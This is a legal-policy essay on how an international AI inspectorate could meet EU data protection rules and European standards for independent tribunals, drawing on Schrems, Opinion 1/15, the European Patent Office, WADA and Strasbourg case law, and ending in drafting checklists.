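Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, complained to the Irish data protection commissioner in June 2013. Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to the United States, where he said the law did not protect it from surveillance. The commissioner rejected the complaint, partly because the European Commission had decided in 2000 that American protection was adequate.

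In October 2015, in Schrems I, the CJEU declared the Commission's decision invalid. It held that "adequate" protection must be essentially equivalent to that in the EU. Another legal system may use different means, provided they work in practice.

In *Solange II*, the same phrase refers to the core of the Basic Law's protection. The CJEU compares protection with the GDPR, read in the light of the EU Charter, and has rejected national constitutions as the standard. Its test covers a narrower subject, personal data, in much greater detail.

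The equivalence test for personal data is also easier to invoke. Someone who challenges EU law before Germany's Constitutional Court has to show a general decline in the protection of fundamental rights, whereas Max Schrems's complaint about his own Facebook account led the EU Court of Justice to strike down two arrangements for transferring data to the United States.

The second of these was the Privacy Shield, which the CJEU struck down in Schrems II. Under one American law, a special court approved whole surveillance programmes once a year without checking whether the agencies were targeting the right people. Under a presidential order, the agencies could collect data in bulk while it was on its way to the United States, and no judge reviewed this. The CJEU found that the rules did not limit either kind of surveillance to what was strictly necessary.

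Europeans also lacked an effective remedy. The United States had offered an ombudsperson, but this official was appointed by the Secretary of State, belonged to the State Department and had no particular protection against dismissal. The arrangement gave the ombudsperson no power to bind the intelligence services. The court required that people have access to an independent body that could order an agency to show them their data, correct it or erase it.

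### What Opinion 1/15 requires of a treaty

A treaty can fail this test before it enters into force. Verfassungsblog's *Data Protection, Data Transfers, and International Agreements* (2017) describes Opinion 1/15, which concerned the agreement with Canada on airline passengers' records, as the court's first ruling on whether a draft international agreement is compatible with the Charter.

Airlines would have sent Canada the booking records of every passenger flying there from the EU. Canadian officials would have run the records through automated checks before each plane landed and could have kept them for up to five years. The Commission defended the system by saying that passenger records had helped Canada arrest 178 people among 28 million travellers in the year to March 2015.

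According to the CJEU's *Press Release No 84/17* (2017), the judges found the systematic transfer of all passengers' data essentially permissible, so the scale of the transfer was not in itself the problem. This gives some support to an inspectorate's case for transferring data, since preventing an AI catastrophe is presumably as good a reason as preventing terrorism.

The agreement failed on its details. Its annex listed 19 kinds of data, and the CJEU (2017) found three of them too vague. One ended in "etc.", another covered "all available contact information", and the third was a free-text field for general remarks. Canada had promised to delete any data not on the list, but the list was too unclear for that to help. Data about religion or health needed a separate justification, more solid than the general aim of fighting terrorism, and the court found none. An AI treaty that let inspectors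 demand "all relevant logs" would also be too vague.

Passengers had also given their details to an airline to book a flight. The court held that their consent to that use did not cover a security check, so the agreement needed another legal basis. By the same reasoning, people who type a question into a chatbot have not consented to an inspectorate reading it.

According to Mondaq's *CJEU Has Released Opinion on EU-Canada Passenger Name Record Agreement*, the court also said Canada could disclose the data to another government only under an agreement between that country and the EU, or if the EU had found that country's protection equivalent.

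The EU's limits on transferring personal data are awkward for an organisation that exists to report to its members. The EU has not found that China protects personal data adequately, and its 2023 decision on the United States covers companies that sign up to its rules, not federal agencies. The Inspectorate could therefore hardly send European personal data to either government routinely. It would seldom need to, because it can show that a training run exceeded the limit without naming the engineer who started it.

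### The Patent Organisation as a template

The European Commission made its first adequacy finding for an international organisation on 15 July 2025, when it adopted *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1382* (2025). The decision concerns the European Patent Organisation, which has 39 member states and holds the names, addresses and payment details of people who apply for patents.

The organisation's Administrative Council, on which the member states sit, adopted binding data protection rules in June 2021 and modelled them closely on the EU's own. Employees who break the rules face disciplinary action, and individuals can rely on them in a complaint. The organisation may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes. It may use the data for another purpose if that purpose is compatible with the original one, if the person explicitly agrees, or if the organisation's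 own law provides for it as a necessary and proportionate measure.

When data leaks, the unit responsible must tell the organisation's data protection officer without undue delay, and within 72 hours where feasible, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high, the unit must also tell the people affected. Anyone may ask to see, correct or erase their data. The organisation has one month to reply, and may take two more if the requests are complex or numerous. The European Commission accepted some exceptions that patent law makes unavoidable. For example, an inventor cannot have personal details erased from a published patent application.

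A data protection officer and a data protection board oversee compliance with the rules. The officer is an employee whom the President of the Patent Office appoints for three to five years. The officer can enter every office and open every file. The officer carried out three audits in 2023 and four in 2024. The board consists of three outside experts, whom the President also appoints, for three years at a time. None of them may have worked for the organisation in the past ten years. If the officer finds a violation and the board confirms the remedy, the organisation must carry out that remedy.

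An individual who wants redress goes through several stages, separate from the boards of appeal that hear patent disputes:

1. The person asks the unit that handled the data to review what it did.
2. If the answer is unsatisfactory, or none comes within three months, the person complains to the data protection board. The board gives a reasoned opinion and can recommend compensation.
3. The head of the body concerned, usually the President, takes a final decision, and must explain in writing any departure from the opinion.
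4. An employee can challenge that decision at the International Labour Organization's tribunal. Anyone else can ask for arbitration. The Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague chooses the arbitrator, the organisation pays the arbitrator's fees, and the award is binding.

The European Commission also examined what happens when a government asks the organisation for data. Immunity allows the organisation to refuse, but its founding states gave it a duty to cooperate with their authorities, for instance in the administration of justice. The President decides on each request. An authority in a member state has to show that it needs the data for a specific purpose, and an authority in any other country has to satisfy the organisation's rules on transfers.

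The EDPB had given its opinion on the draft ten weeks earlier. It welcomed the plan and found the organisation's rules very similar to the GDPR, but it had reservations about enforcement because the opinions of the organisation's own board on individual complaints do not bind the President. Under EU case law, a supervisory body should have binding powers. The EDPB asked the Commission to make sure that the board's opinions would be binding. The final decision did not change this, so a complainant who wins before the board may still have to go to arbitration.

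The EDPB was also unsure how data would be protected once the organisation passed it to its own member states. Some of these, such as Türkiye and Serbia, are outside the EU and the European Economic Area. All of them have ratified the European Convention on Human Rights, but the EDPB noted that ratification alone does not prove equivalent protection. In response, the final decision cites the organisation's internal guidance, which requires that the level of protection not fall when a member state receives data.

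The last reservation concerned requests from police and intelligence services. The organisation had never received one, so its rules for handling them were untested. The EDPB asked how the duty to cooperate fitted with the organisation's immunity and how much discretion the President had. The Commission replied in the final decision that the President may reject a request, but the criteria for doing so remain sparse.

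The Commission must review its adequacy finding at least every four years and can suspend it. A new inspectorate should not expect to have such a finding when it opens. The Patent Organisation waited four years for one after adopting its rules, and the Commission examined the Organisation's practice as well as its texts. During its first years, the Inspectorate would have to rely on agreements under Article 46.

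### Why an inspectorate is a harder case

People who apply for a patent know that the Patent Office has their details, but an AI inspectorate would collect much of its information about people without their knowledge. When the Patent Organisation obtains data about someone from a third party, it must normally tell that person within a month and say where the data came from. If the inspectorate followed the same rule, it would normally have to tell an engineer that a colleague had reported him.

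The Patent Organisation's rules allow it to restrict a person's rights during certain investigations if it records the reasons, consults the data protection officer and lifts the restriction once those reasons no longer apply. It can also delay telling the person about the restriction. Similar rules could help the Inspectorate protect a whistleblower. They would work less well for a tip from a government, because the Inspectorate may not know how that government obtained the information, and so cannot judge whether it did so lawfully.

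Security services are the larger worry. The United States and China are not parties to the European Convention, so the Inspectorate could not offer even the limited assurance that the Patent Organisation's membership gives. After the first inspection, a member state's intelligence service might ask for an engineer's messages or take them without asking. Governments would lend the Inspectorate many of its experts, and immunity would not stop an expert from passing information to their own government. The Commission would probably want to know who can open a file, whether the system records each opening, and who reads that record.

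Bulk logs are difficult because they are large and almost everyone in them is irrelevant to the inspection. The Canadian agreement at least concerned people who were crossing a border. The Inspectorate wants to know how AI systems behaved, and chatbot users have done nothing that interests it. I doubt a court would accept routine copying of their conversations when inspectors could learn most of what they need from technical records.

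Some governments will reasonably see a double standard here, since the EU treaties leave member states' own intelligence services largely to national law. The drafter still has to work within it, because the CJEU holds that the national security clause benefits only EU member states, and a company in Frankfurt has to obey the CJEU.

### The anti-doping comparison

Anti-doping work is a closer match to the daily work of inspection. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), a private body in Montreal, writes a code that national anti-doping organisations carry out. These organisations test athletes without warning, record where athletes train and spend the night, and collect tips from informants. The EDPB's *Recommendations 1/2025 on the 2027 WADA World Anti-Doping Code* (February 2025) examined a draft of the code's next version at the Commission's request.

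The EDPB rejected consent as a legal basis because athletes who refuse face negative consequences. It found the definitions of "raw information" and "anti-doping intelligence" too broad and objected to a list of purposes that began "includes, but is not limited to". The draft also let organisations share data with almost any person or body. The EDPB wanted the draft to specify who could receive data and for what purpose, and to require recipients to delete the data once they no longer needed it.

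The draft set a ten-year retention period for several kinds of record, including athletes' overnight addresses and the files of closed investigations. The EDPB considered ten years very long, and probably disproportionate for an investigation that had found nothing. For research on old samples, the rules required laboratories only to remove direct identifiers such as names. The EDPB recommended proper pseudonymisation or anonymisation where the research allowed it.

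Athletes could see their own data unless this "plainly conflicts with the integrity of the anti-doping system", an exception the EDPB thought far too vague. The EDPB also repeated an earlier request for a right to a remedy and to compensation. An inspectorate's lawyers would be tempted to use wording like this exception, because it gives investigators more discretion.

WADA tried to accommodate different legal systems by setting a minimum standard and requiring organisations to follow stricter national law where it exists. The EDPB welcomed the idea but doubted it would work, because an organisation that followed the stricter law might face penalties for breaking the code. Citing *Kadi I*, the EDPB said that member states cannot adopt parts of the code that conflict with the GDPR and that national anti-doping authorities must refuse to apply them. A German escort would likewise have to refuse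 to apply any rule in an AI treaty that conflicted with the GDPR. The treaty should therefore provide that a state does not breach it by obeying data protection law, as long as the state offers another way to settle the suspicion.

WADA is in an easier position than an inspectorate would be in one respect: its main database is in Canada, whose privacy law for businesses the Commission has found adequate. An international organisation in Montreal could not rely on that finding if its immunity shielded it from Canadian regulators. WADA's revised *International Standard for Data Protection* takes effect on 1 January 2027.

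### Inspecting without copying

Many of these difficulties shrink if inspectors leave the personal data where it is. Suppose they want to know whether the data centre near Frankfurt exceeded a limit on training. They could bring a program that both sides have examined beforehand, and the operator could run it on its own machines while the inspectors watch. The program would read the logs and give the inspectors only totals: how many chips ran, for how long, and how much computing each job used.

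The program should not report totals for very small groups, because a total for one engineer's night shift may be personal data, while a total for a whole data centre is not. The analysis itself must still comply with the GDPR, whose definition of processing includes making data available. Inspectors who read users' conversations on a screen in the server hall are therefore not exempt just because they copied nothing. The program should hide the text of conversations.

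Inspectors who want to know whether a model will help with a weapon can write their own test questions. If they need to see how real people used the model, they could draw a small random sample of conversations and have software remove names and contact details before anyone reads it. Cameras can blur faces before storing images, and need to keep only those that show someone moving a chip.

An operator could still feed the program false logs, so inspectors would have to check its results against electricity use and footage from their own cameras. The Inspectorate would also not have the records behind the total if the operator disputed it a year later and a tribunal wanted to see them. The inspectors could leave a sealed copy of the records with the operator, much as the Italian tax officials did, until the time for an appeal has passed.

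### Drafting checklist

A charter that hopes for an adequacy decision, or for a workable agreement under Article 46, should contain at least the following:

1. Data protection rules with the same binding force as the rest of the charter, on which individuals can rely against the Inspectorate.
2. An annex that names each type of record inspectors may demand, without "etc.", "including" or "all available".
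3. A ban on using the data for anything except checking compliance with the treaty. Tax, immigration and commercial intelligence are the obvious temptations.
4. A legal duty on companies to provide the data, in place of consent from employees or users.
5. Analysis on site as the normal method. Inspectors who want a copy should record why the work could not be done without one, and have the escort approve it.
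6. A separate justification for any use of data about health, politics or other special categories.
7. A retention period for each type of record. If an inspection finds no breach, the Inspectorate should delete the personal data as soon as nobody can appeal.
8. A 72-hour limit for reporting leaks internally and a one-month limit for answering requests, as at the Patent Organisation.
9. A data protection officer and an outside board. The board's decisions on complaints should bind the head of the Inspectorate, who should not appoint its members.
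10. Separate storage for the identities of whistleblowers, with a rule on when the Inspectorate may delay telling people that it holds data about them. The board should be able to check each delay.
11. Breach reports without personal data. If a government needs a name, it should apply for it and show that it will give the data equivalent protection.
12. Written criteria for refusing requests from police and intelligence services, and a yearly public count of the requests received and granted. The charter should not copy the Patent Organisation's general duty to cooperate.
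13. A record of every time someone opens a file, which the data protection officer checks, and penalties for seconded staff who pass data to their own governments.
14. Access to an independent tribunal or arbitrator at no prohibitive cost, with power to order the Inspectorate to correct or erase data and to pay compensation.

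## Remedies: the independent tribunal an inspectorate would need

An outside data protection board could order the Inspectorate to delete an engineer's messages, but only a tribunal could set aside a false breach report or compensate the operator near Frankfurt for months without chips. European judges have described in some detail the kind of tribunal they would accept, mostly in disputes about patents, school fees and jobs.

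### Five complaints about the European Patent Office

In October 2011, a board of appeal at the European Patent Office revoked a patent on a way of packaging wine in aluminium cans, held by the Australian company Barokes, after ten opponents challenged it. Companies in the Mundipharma group wanted broader protection for a slow-release form of the painkiller oxycodone than the Office would grant. *German Constitutional Court rejects complaints against Boards of Appeal* (Klos 2023) reports that both took their cases to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. They and the other complainants argued that the boards of appeal were not independent enough to count as courts and had not treated them fairly.

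The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 8 November 2022* (2022) dismissed all five complaints as inadmissible, twelve years after the first was filed. The order nevertheless contains the court's fullest account of the minimum standard of effective legal protection, the least that the Basic Law requires of an international body's appeal system. The court developed this standard from the passage on courts in *Solange II* and interpreted it in light of the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU Charter.

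The standard applies only when Germany transfers sovereign powers, so the Basic Law might not require a tribunal for an inspectorate that worked through German escorts. The standard would still be worth meeting, because German courts could not help the operator if only foreign governments acted on a breach report.

The order requires the following:

1. Recourse against the organisation's own acts. No rule may make it practically impossible to get a judge's decision, or unreasonably difficult without good reason. A three-day deadline for suing over a 400-page report would probably fail.
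2. One full review of fact and law. A second tier is optional and may be narrow, like the Patent Office's Enlarged Board of Appeal, which reviews other boards' decisions mainly for serious procedural defects.
3. Separation from the administration. No judge may decide on a measure that he or she worked on earlier as an official. Appearances can matter too. If judges belong to the same hierarchy as the inspectors, a company may suspect them of siding with colleagues.
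4. Secure judges. Nobody may give them instructions or put subtler pressure on them, and the rules must say when someone can dismiss them.
5. A fair hearing. The parties must be able to see the file, submit evidence and comment on the facts and the law. The tribunal may not decide on a ground that a well-informed party could not have foreseen.
6. Effective sanctions when the organisation has violated someone's rights.
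7. Appropriate means of challenge and defence, and a free choice of competent lawyers.

On the right to a fair hearing, the judges cited a 1997 Strasbourg ruling against France that fits AI inspections well. Under that ruling, parties need a real opportunity to comment on technical evidence, especially when it is likely to decide the case and a court lacks the expertise to assess it. The Frankfurt operator should therefore be able to question whoever counted the chips before the tribunal's own expert finishes a report.

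The court assesses the system as a whole, so strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another. It also accepts that international tribunals differ from German courts. For example, international judges commonly serve fixed terms that governments can renew, and in its order the court does not object to that in itself.

### Judges who depended on the president

Until 2016 the boards of appeal were a department of the Patent Office. One of the Office's vice-presidents ran the department, took instructions from the president and normally also chaired the Enlarged Board. The president proposed the boards' members for appointment, gave an opinion on whether to reappoint them, and could propose disciplinary action against them. The member states' representatives on the Administrative Council made the final decisions, but the German judges thought the president's powers could still influence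 how a board member decided a case.

Short terms made this worse, because a Board member who hoped for another term had a reason not to annoy the president. Members served five years, compared with six for judges at the EU's courts and nine for judges in Strasbourg, who cannot be re-elected.

The boards had noticed the problem themselves. Klos recalls that in 2014 the Enlarged Board declared its own chairman biased. The Federal Constitutional Court came unusually close to saying that an international body had failed its test. It wrote that several factors had threatened the members' independence, and that there were arguments that the old system fell below the minimum.

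The member states reformed the system from July 2016. The boards became a separate unit under their own president, who answers only to the Administrative Council. In February 2017 the Office's president delegated to the boards' president the power to propose members, advise on their reappointment and propose disciplinary action. The Office's president and a new committee of six, three of them serving or former judges, jointly propose who should head the boards. The boards also moved to a building on the edge of Munich. The German judges found that these changes had largely removed the defects, even though the five-year terms remained.

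The reform has weak points. Klos notes that the Office's president still controls the boards' budget. The delegation of powers also rests only on a decision by the president, which allows the president to take the powers back in exceptional circumstances. The court answered that taking them back would violate the organisation's implementing rules, which are based on the delegation staying in place.

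An inspectorate could avoid these arguments by keeping its director-general out of the tribunal's affairs from the start. The charter should specify who appoints the judges, who can remove them and who sets their budget. Procedural details can go in rules that the member states can change more easily, because the standard may rise, and a tribunal that meets it when Germany signs the treaty could fail it twenty years later. The European Patent Office's *Information from the Contracting / Extension States* (2000) reported a case in which German judges had held that the old boards met the constitutional minimum. Since then the European courts, especially the Strasbourg court, have become stricter about separating judges from administrators.

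### Who can complain, and about what

Small panels of the Constitutional Court used to let companies challenge Patent Office decisions directly, but the 2022 order rejected that practice. A complaint now has to concern something that German authorities did or failed to do. It can challenge the act of approval, or it can argue that the government and the Bundestag failed to act when the organisation fell below the minimum. The judge in charge of the Patent Office cases warned the complainants about this in a letter in October 2018, but they kept challenging the boards' decisions.

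The court calls this an indirect power of review. It covers both the treaty's text and the organisation's conduct after the treaty enters into force. If the rules themselves cause a practice to fall below the minimum, the act of approval can become unconstitutional years later.

German authorities also have a continuing duty to monitor the organisation. If its protection of rights becomes inadequate, they must try to correct this, if necessary by seeking an amendment to the treaty. If the organisation takes acts that the treaty does not cover, they must use the legal and political means available to them to have those acts withdrawn, and limit their effects in Germany in the meantime. The authorities can largely choose how to do this, and violate the duty only if they do nothing or take measures that are plainly unsuitable or fall well short of the aim.

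Suppose the Inspectorate's tribunal regularly refused to let companies see camera footage. The Frankfurt operator could complain that the German government knew about this and did nothing. If it won, the Inspectorate's decisions might become inapplicable in Germany, a consequence the court mentions in its press release, *Constitutional complaints challenging the European Patent Office’s system of appeal inadmissible* (2023). The ruling could not restart deliveries from the United States. It would be useful mainly for pressing the German government to have the tribunal's rules changed.

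Many of the companies most affected by an AI treaty could not bring such a complaint. The court held that companies based outside the EU cannot rely on the Basic Law's substantive rights, including the right to effective legal protection. That excluded Barokes and complainants from the United States and Switzerland. A British company lost its standing through Brexit, even though it had complained years earlier, because the court assesses standing on the day it decides. Foreign companies do have the right to be heard, but only before German courts, which do not include a board of appeal.

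An American developer's German subsidiary could still complain if it ran a data centre from Frankfurt, but perhaps not if it did little actual business there. Companies from other EU states need a sufficient link to Germany. Barokes would have been in a different position in Strasbourg, because the Convention protects companies regardless of their nationality.

### A complaints board that refused to hear a complaint

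An independent tribunal is little use in a case that it decides it cannot hear. The European Schools, an international organisation, teach the children of EU staff and admit other children for a fee. In the 2003/2004 school year their Board of Governors raised the fees, in some cases by more than 30%. Parents in Frankfurt thought this excessive and went to the schools' Complaints Board, whose members come from a list drawn up by the EU's Court of Justice. In November 2004 the chairman of the Complaints Board declared that it had no jurisdiction over fees.

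The parents then sued in Frankfurt and at first won, but the appeal court ruled in 2008 that the school had immunity. The Federal Court of Justice agreed a year later. The Constitutional Court's German text, *Zur Gewährleistung effektiven Grundrechtsschutzes bei der Übertragung von Hoheitsrechten auf zwischenstaatliche Einrichtungen* (2018), records that the Federal Court of Justice acknowledged a gap in legal protection but held that it did not give German courts jurisdiction.

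The Constitutional Court rejected the parents' complaint in July 2018. Its English summary, *Effective protection of fundamental rights must be guaranteed* (2018), adds to the list a requirement that tribunals actually use the jurisdiction they have. But the parents had not shown that the chairman's refusal was more than a single mistake. Fourteen years after the refusal, the school itself said that he had misread the rules.

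The schools' statute gave the board jurisdiction in general terms and left the details to other rules, which did not mention fees. An AI charter should state that the tribunal can hear a challenge to any decision of the Inspectorate, even if no procedural rule mentions that kind of decision. The charter could also let a company go to a court in the country where the decision took effect if the tribunal declined its case. The Federal Constitutional Court confirmed that a treaty may open national courts to individuals and waive immunity for that purpose. Member states would dislike the prospect of such cases in national courts, so they would have a reason to give the tribunal clear jurisdiction from the beginning.

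### Is the German standard too low?

Some patent lawyers thought the court had been too lenient with the Patent Office. *German Federal Constitutional Court Dismisses Appeals against the EPO's System of Appeals*, written by a patent attorney and published by Wolters Kluwer, called it "a bit appalling" that foreign companies could not rely on these rights. It concluded that any further improvement at the Office would have to come from politicians, if it came at all.

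Mike Snodin, a reader of the article, asked why the court had not simply applied the Strasbourg case law on independent judges, since every member state of the Patent Organisation is bound by the Convention. He doubted that powers a president had delegated, and might take back, could guarantee anything. Another reader pointed out that a ruling within five or six years would have come before Brexit and the 2016 reform, and might have gone the other way.

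The criticism about delay is hard to answer, because a court that demands justice within a reasonable time took twelve years to decide the first complaint. The criticism of the standard is less convincing. The Patent Organisation had 38 member states, and each could have insisted on its own constitutional rules. An AI treaty that had to satisfy every member's full procedural law would probably never enter into force. A shared minimum standard would allow a tribunal whose procedures differ from those of German, American and Chinese courts.

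The pending complaints may also have helped bring about the reform. Klos reports that experts expected a ruling against the Office to put pressure on the German government, and perhaps lead to a diplomatic conference to rebuild the system. The member states carried out the reform while they faced that risk, but the complaints may not have caused it, since the Office's staff and users had been protesting too. Even if the complaints did help the tribunal get its own president, the twelve years of uncertainty were a serious drawback.

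### When European courts accept immunity

The German order sets out what parliament must ensure an organisation offers before Germany gives it power. The European Court of Human Rights addressed the same subject by asking when a national court may refuse to hear a claim against an organisation.

Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy, two British programmers, worked from 1977 at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt. They were never formally on its staff, and a series of companies, at one point including their own, supplied their services. When the arrangement ended in 1990, they argued that German law on temporary workers had made them the agency's employees. The agency claimed immunity, and the German labour courts dismissed the case.

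In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found no violation. It accepted that the agency's immunity served a legitimate purpose. An important factor was whether the two men had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights, and the judges thought they had. They could have gone to the agency's Appeals Board, which could have decided for itself whether they counted as staff, or they could have claimed damages from the companies that had hired them out.

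The court was satisfied with the Appeals Board as a remedy, although the two men had not tried it and could fairly reply that nobody knew whether it would have agreed to hear them.

Roland Klausecker lost his left hand, his left eye and parts of his right fingers in an accident at eighteen, and later became an engineer. According to the European Court of Human Rights' decision in *Klausecker v. Germany* (2015), he passed the European Patent Office's tests for a job as an examiner in 2005, but the Office rejected him because of his medical report. Only staff could use its internal appeals. The German Constitutional Court declined his complaint because a refusal to hire him had no legal effect outside the organisation. The Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which handles the Office's staff disputes, said it could not hear job applicants. It admitted that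 this left a legal vacuum and urged the Office to waive its immunity or agree to arbitration.

The Office offered Klausecker arbitration with a private hearing. Each side would choose one arbitrator, those two would choose a third, and the Office would pay their fees. He declined, partly because he wanted a public hearing. The Strasbourg court's press release, *Complaints about lack of access to court in two cases concerning employment* (2015), reports that the judges then declared his complaint inadmissible by a majority. Techrights (2018) quotes their reasoning that Germany would have been responsible only if the Office's protection had been manifestly deficient, and that the offer of arbitration gave him another reasonable way to have his case examined.

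The decision helps international organisations, because an offer of arbitration made after the dispute began was enough. Making offers this late would be risky for the Inspectorate. A rejected applicant can look for another job while the parties argue about arbitrators, but a data centre may lose its customers in that time. The Inspectorate would also be deciding, case by case, which companies got a remedy.

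The Strasbourg court does not insist on an alternative remedy in every case. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 men and boys from Srebrenica, a UN-declared safe area guarded by Dutch peacekeepers. Relatives sued the UN in the Dutch courts, which upheld its immunity. In *Stichting Mothers of Srebrenica and Others v. the Netherlands* (2013), the Strasbourg court rejected their complaint, although they had no other way to sue the UN. It held that immunity does not automatically violate the Convention when no alternative exists, and that national courts should not judge military operations that the Security Council has authorised under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The relatives could still sue the Dutch state, which the Netherlands' Supreme Court held partly liable in 2019 for the deaths of about 350 of the men.

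An inspectorate that the Security Council created under Chapter VII would cite this decision. The comparison with a military operation is weak, because judges can review a chip count in Frankfurt without second-guessing a commander. The decision also does not address the Basic Law or EU measures that implement a breach report.

### Compulsory arbitration after Semenya

In July 2025, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights gave drafters reason to doubt that every arbitration clause is adequate, even if *Klausecker* might have led them to think so.

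In 2018 the body that is now World Athletics adopted rules requiring some women with differences of sex development to lower their natural testosterone to run certain distances internationally. Under those rules, the South African runner Caster Semenya could challenge them only before the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), a private tribunal in Lausanne. CAS rejected her case, though it was seriously concerned about whether athletes could keep their testosterone below the limit. She appealed to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which could set the decision aside only if it was incompatible with public policy. The court dismissed her appeal in 2020.

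The Grand Chamber held by 15 votes to 2 that Switzerland had violated the athlete's right to a fair hearing. Its press release, *Violation of international athlete’s right to a fair hearing* (2025), explains that her case needed a "particularly rigorous examination" because a sports body had imposed the arbitration on her, the dispute concerned her civil rights, and Swiss law treated those rights as fundamental. The Swiss court had instead accepted the arbitrators' conclusions on the points where the arbitrators had expressed doubts.

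Semenya won nothing on the testosterone rules themselves. The judges decided by 13 votes to 4 that her complaints about privacy and discrimination fell outside Switzerland's jurisdiction, because she lived in South Africa and World Athletics is based in Monaco. Haynes (2026) argues in *Semenya v. Switzerland. Application No. 10934/21* that this leaves a serious gap, because private bodies can send disputes to Switzerland and avoid scrutiny of what their rules do to people elsewhere. He notes that the Swiss court had only once overturned a CAS award on public policy grounds.

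AI developers could be in a similar position if chip makers were allowed to sell only to companies that agree to arbitrate any dispute with the Inspectorate. A developer that needs chips would have about as much choice about arbitration as a runner who needs races. If the arbitrators sat in Switzerland or Germany under national arbitration law, that country's courts would probably have to examine their decisions closely. The courts might look less closely than in Semenya's case, because the Grand Chamber linked the depth of review to the seriousness of her personal rights, and a company's interests are mostly financial.

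A tribunal created by treaty, outside every national legal system, would have no such court above it. *Semenya* would then not apply directly, and the Strasbourg court would probably use the easier tests from *Waite and Kennedy* and *Klausecker*. This would help the member states, but the tribunal would have to get more right without a national court to correct it.

### Existing tribunals against the checklist

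No existing tribunal could hear the Inspectorate's cases without changes. The UN Ombudsperson only makes recommendations and is not a tribunal. The Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Commission is the closest in subject, but it deals with leaks, not findings that the treaty was breached. It handles disputes between a member state and the organisation, so a chemical company whose secrets leaked would have to persuade its government to act.

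| | Patent Office boards of appeal | Confidentiality Commission | ILO Administrative Tribunal | Court of Arbitration for Sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can bring a case | Parties to patent proceedings | Member states and the organisation | Staff and former staff | Athletes, clubs and sports bodies |
| Review of fact and law | Full | Only in disputes about leaks | Full in principle, but cautious where managers have discretion | Full |
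| Separation from the body under review | Sufficient since 2016 | Member states appoint the members | Strong, since it serves many organisations | Disputed, because sports bodies have structural control |
| Remedy for a private party | Reverses decisions | None | Annuls decisions and awards compensation | Annuls decisions and can award damages |

The ILO tribunal has the best structure to copy. It is separate from nearly all the organisations it judges, so no single director-general can influence its judges' careers. The Inspectorate could share a tribunal with other technical bodies, which would give the judges enough work in quiet years. But the ILO tribunal reads its jurisdiction narrowly, as Klausecker found, and companies cannot bring cases to it.

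The Patent Office's technical boards also seat engineers and scientists beside lawyers as full members, a practice worth copying. A panel that includes someone who has run a data centre is more likely to notice when a repair receipt explains missing chips. Most people with that experience have worked for an AI company, so the rules would have to bar them from cases about their former employers and those employers' close competitors.

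### Access, judges and deadlines

The charter should allow suits by anyone whom an Inspectorate decision names or directly affects, including the operator, a supplier mentioned in the breach report, and an engineer accused of falsifying a log. It should not copy the German rule on foreign companies. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, and a tribunal closed to them would exclude the main companies under inspection.

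People also need to be able to challenge a failure to answer them. The Space Agency's Appeals Board hears disputes about any "explicit or implicit" decision. Under a similar rule, if the Frankfurt operator asked the Inspectorate to correct the chip count and got no answer within, say, thirty days, it could treat the silence as a refusal and sue.

The European Schools' list is a useful model for choosing judges. A committee with a majority of serving or former judges could draw up a list of candidates for the member states to choose from. A single nine-year term, as at the European Court of Human Rights, would remove the worry about reappointment. Only the other judges should be able to remove a colleague, and only for serious misconduct or incapacity. The tribunal should submit its budget directly to the member states, since the European Patent Office's arrangement still attracts criticism.

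Speed matters more here than in most of the cases above. Verfassungsblog's *The Finish Line of Caster Semenya’s Judicial Marathon* says the judgment in her case came six years and two Olympic Games too late. AI chips lose much of their value in a few years, so a company that waited that long would be fighting over hardware worth little. The German order sets no fixed time limit for judgments. It accepts the Patent Office's rule that a board should decide within three months of the hearing, even though the board can extend that period.

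The Inspectorate's tribunal could work faster because most disputes would concern a single site. Companies might have two months to sue, as they do in the EU's courts, and the tribunal six months to decide. Disputes about an inspection still in progress need a duty judge who can rule the same day. A late judgment should have a consequence, or the time limit will not be binding in practice. For example, a breach report could lapse if the tribunal has not ruled in time, unless the company caused the delay.

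### Suspending an order before judgment

A company without chips may be unable to wait even six months for a judgment. The 2022 order does not list interim relief as a separate requirement, but German courts treat it as part of effective protection when waiting would cause harm that a later judgment could not repair.

The drafters first have to decide whether a lawsuit suspends the inspectorate's decision when nobody has asked the tribunal to suspend it. Companies would sue to gain time if every lawsuit did so, but if none did, a false report could ruin a company before its hearing. The default can differ by type of decision. An order to open the building or preserve records should stay in force during a lawsuit because evidence may disappear, while an order to delete model weights should wait for the judgment because deletion can't be undone.

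Stopping chip deliveries falls between these two. EU judges suspend a measure if the company has a plausible case, would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and has an interest that outweighs the public's. They usually regard lost money as reparable unless the company might not survive. A small cloud provider could therefore get a suspension, but a subsidiary of a rich American developer almost certainly could not.

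That result is tolerable if the tribunal can later award full damages, but not if the treaty caps them at a low figure. The tribunal should also have options between stopping deliveries and allowing them, such as letting the chips arrive but having inspectors lock them in a separate hall under camera until the judgment. The operator would keep its place in the manufacturer's queue, and no one could train a model on the chips in the meantime.

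A suspension has to bind the member states as well as the Inspectorate, because the states are withholding the chips. The United States might refuse to let a foreign judge restart exports that it had stopped for its own security reasons. A realistic charter would let the tribunal suspend only the measures that states take because the treaty requires them. Companies would have to challenge measures taken under a state's own export laws in national courts.

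### Damages

The Space Agency's staff rules are a good starting point for the tribunal's powers. Its Appeals Board can annul a decision and order the agency to repair the damage. If annulment would cause major difficulties, the board can award compensation instead. This option needs care in a security body, because the body could claim in almost every case that withdrawing a breach report would cause major difficulties. The tribunal should always be able to declare publicly that a report was wrong, even when it leaves some of the report's consequences in place.

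Whether the Inspectorate should pay for every mistake is a harder question. Automatic liability would be fair to the operator, but it could make inspectors afraid to report a real breach by a company worth a trillion dollars. The EU pays damages only for a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals. Under a similar rule, the Inspectorate would pay if its inspectors ignored repair receipts they already had, but not if they made a reasonable count from bad records. In the second case, the operator would get a correction and its chips back, but no compensation for the months it had lost.

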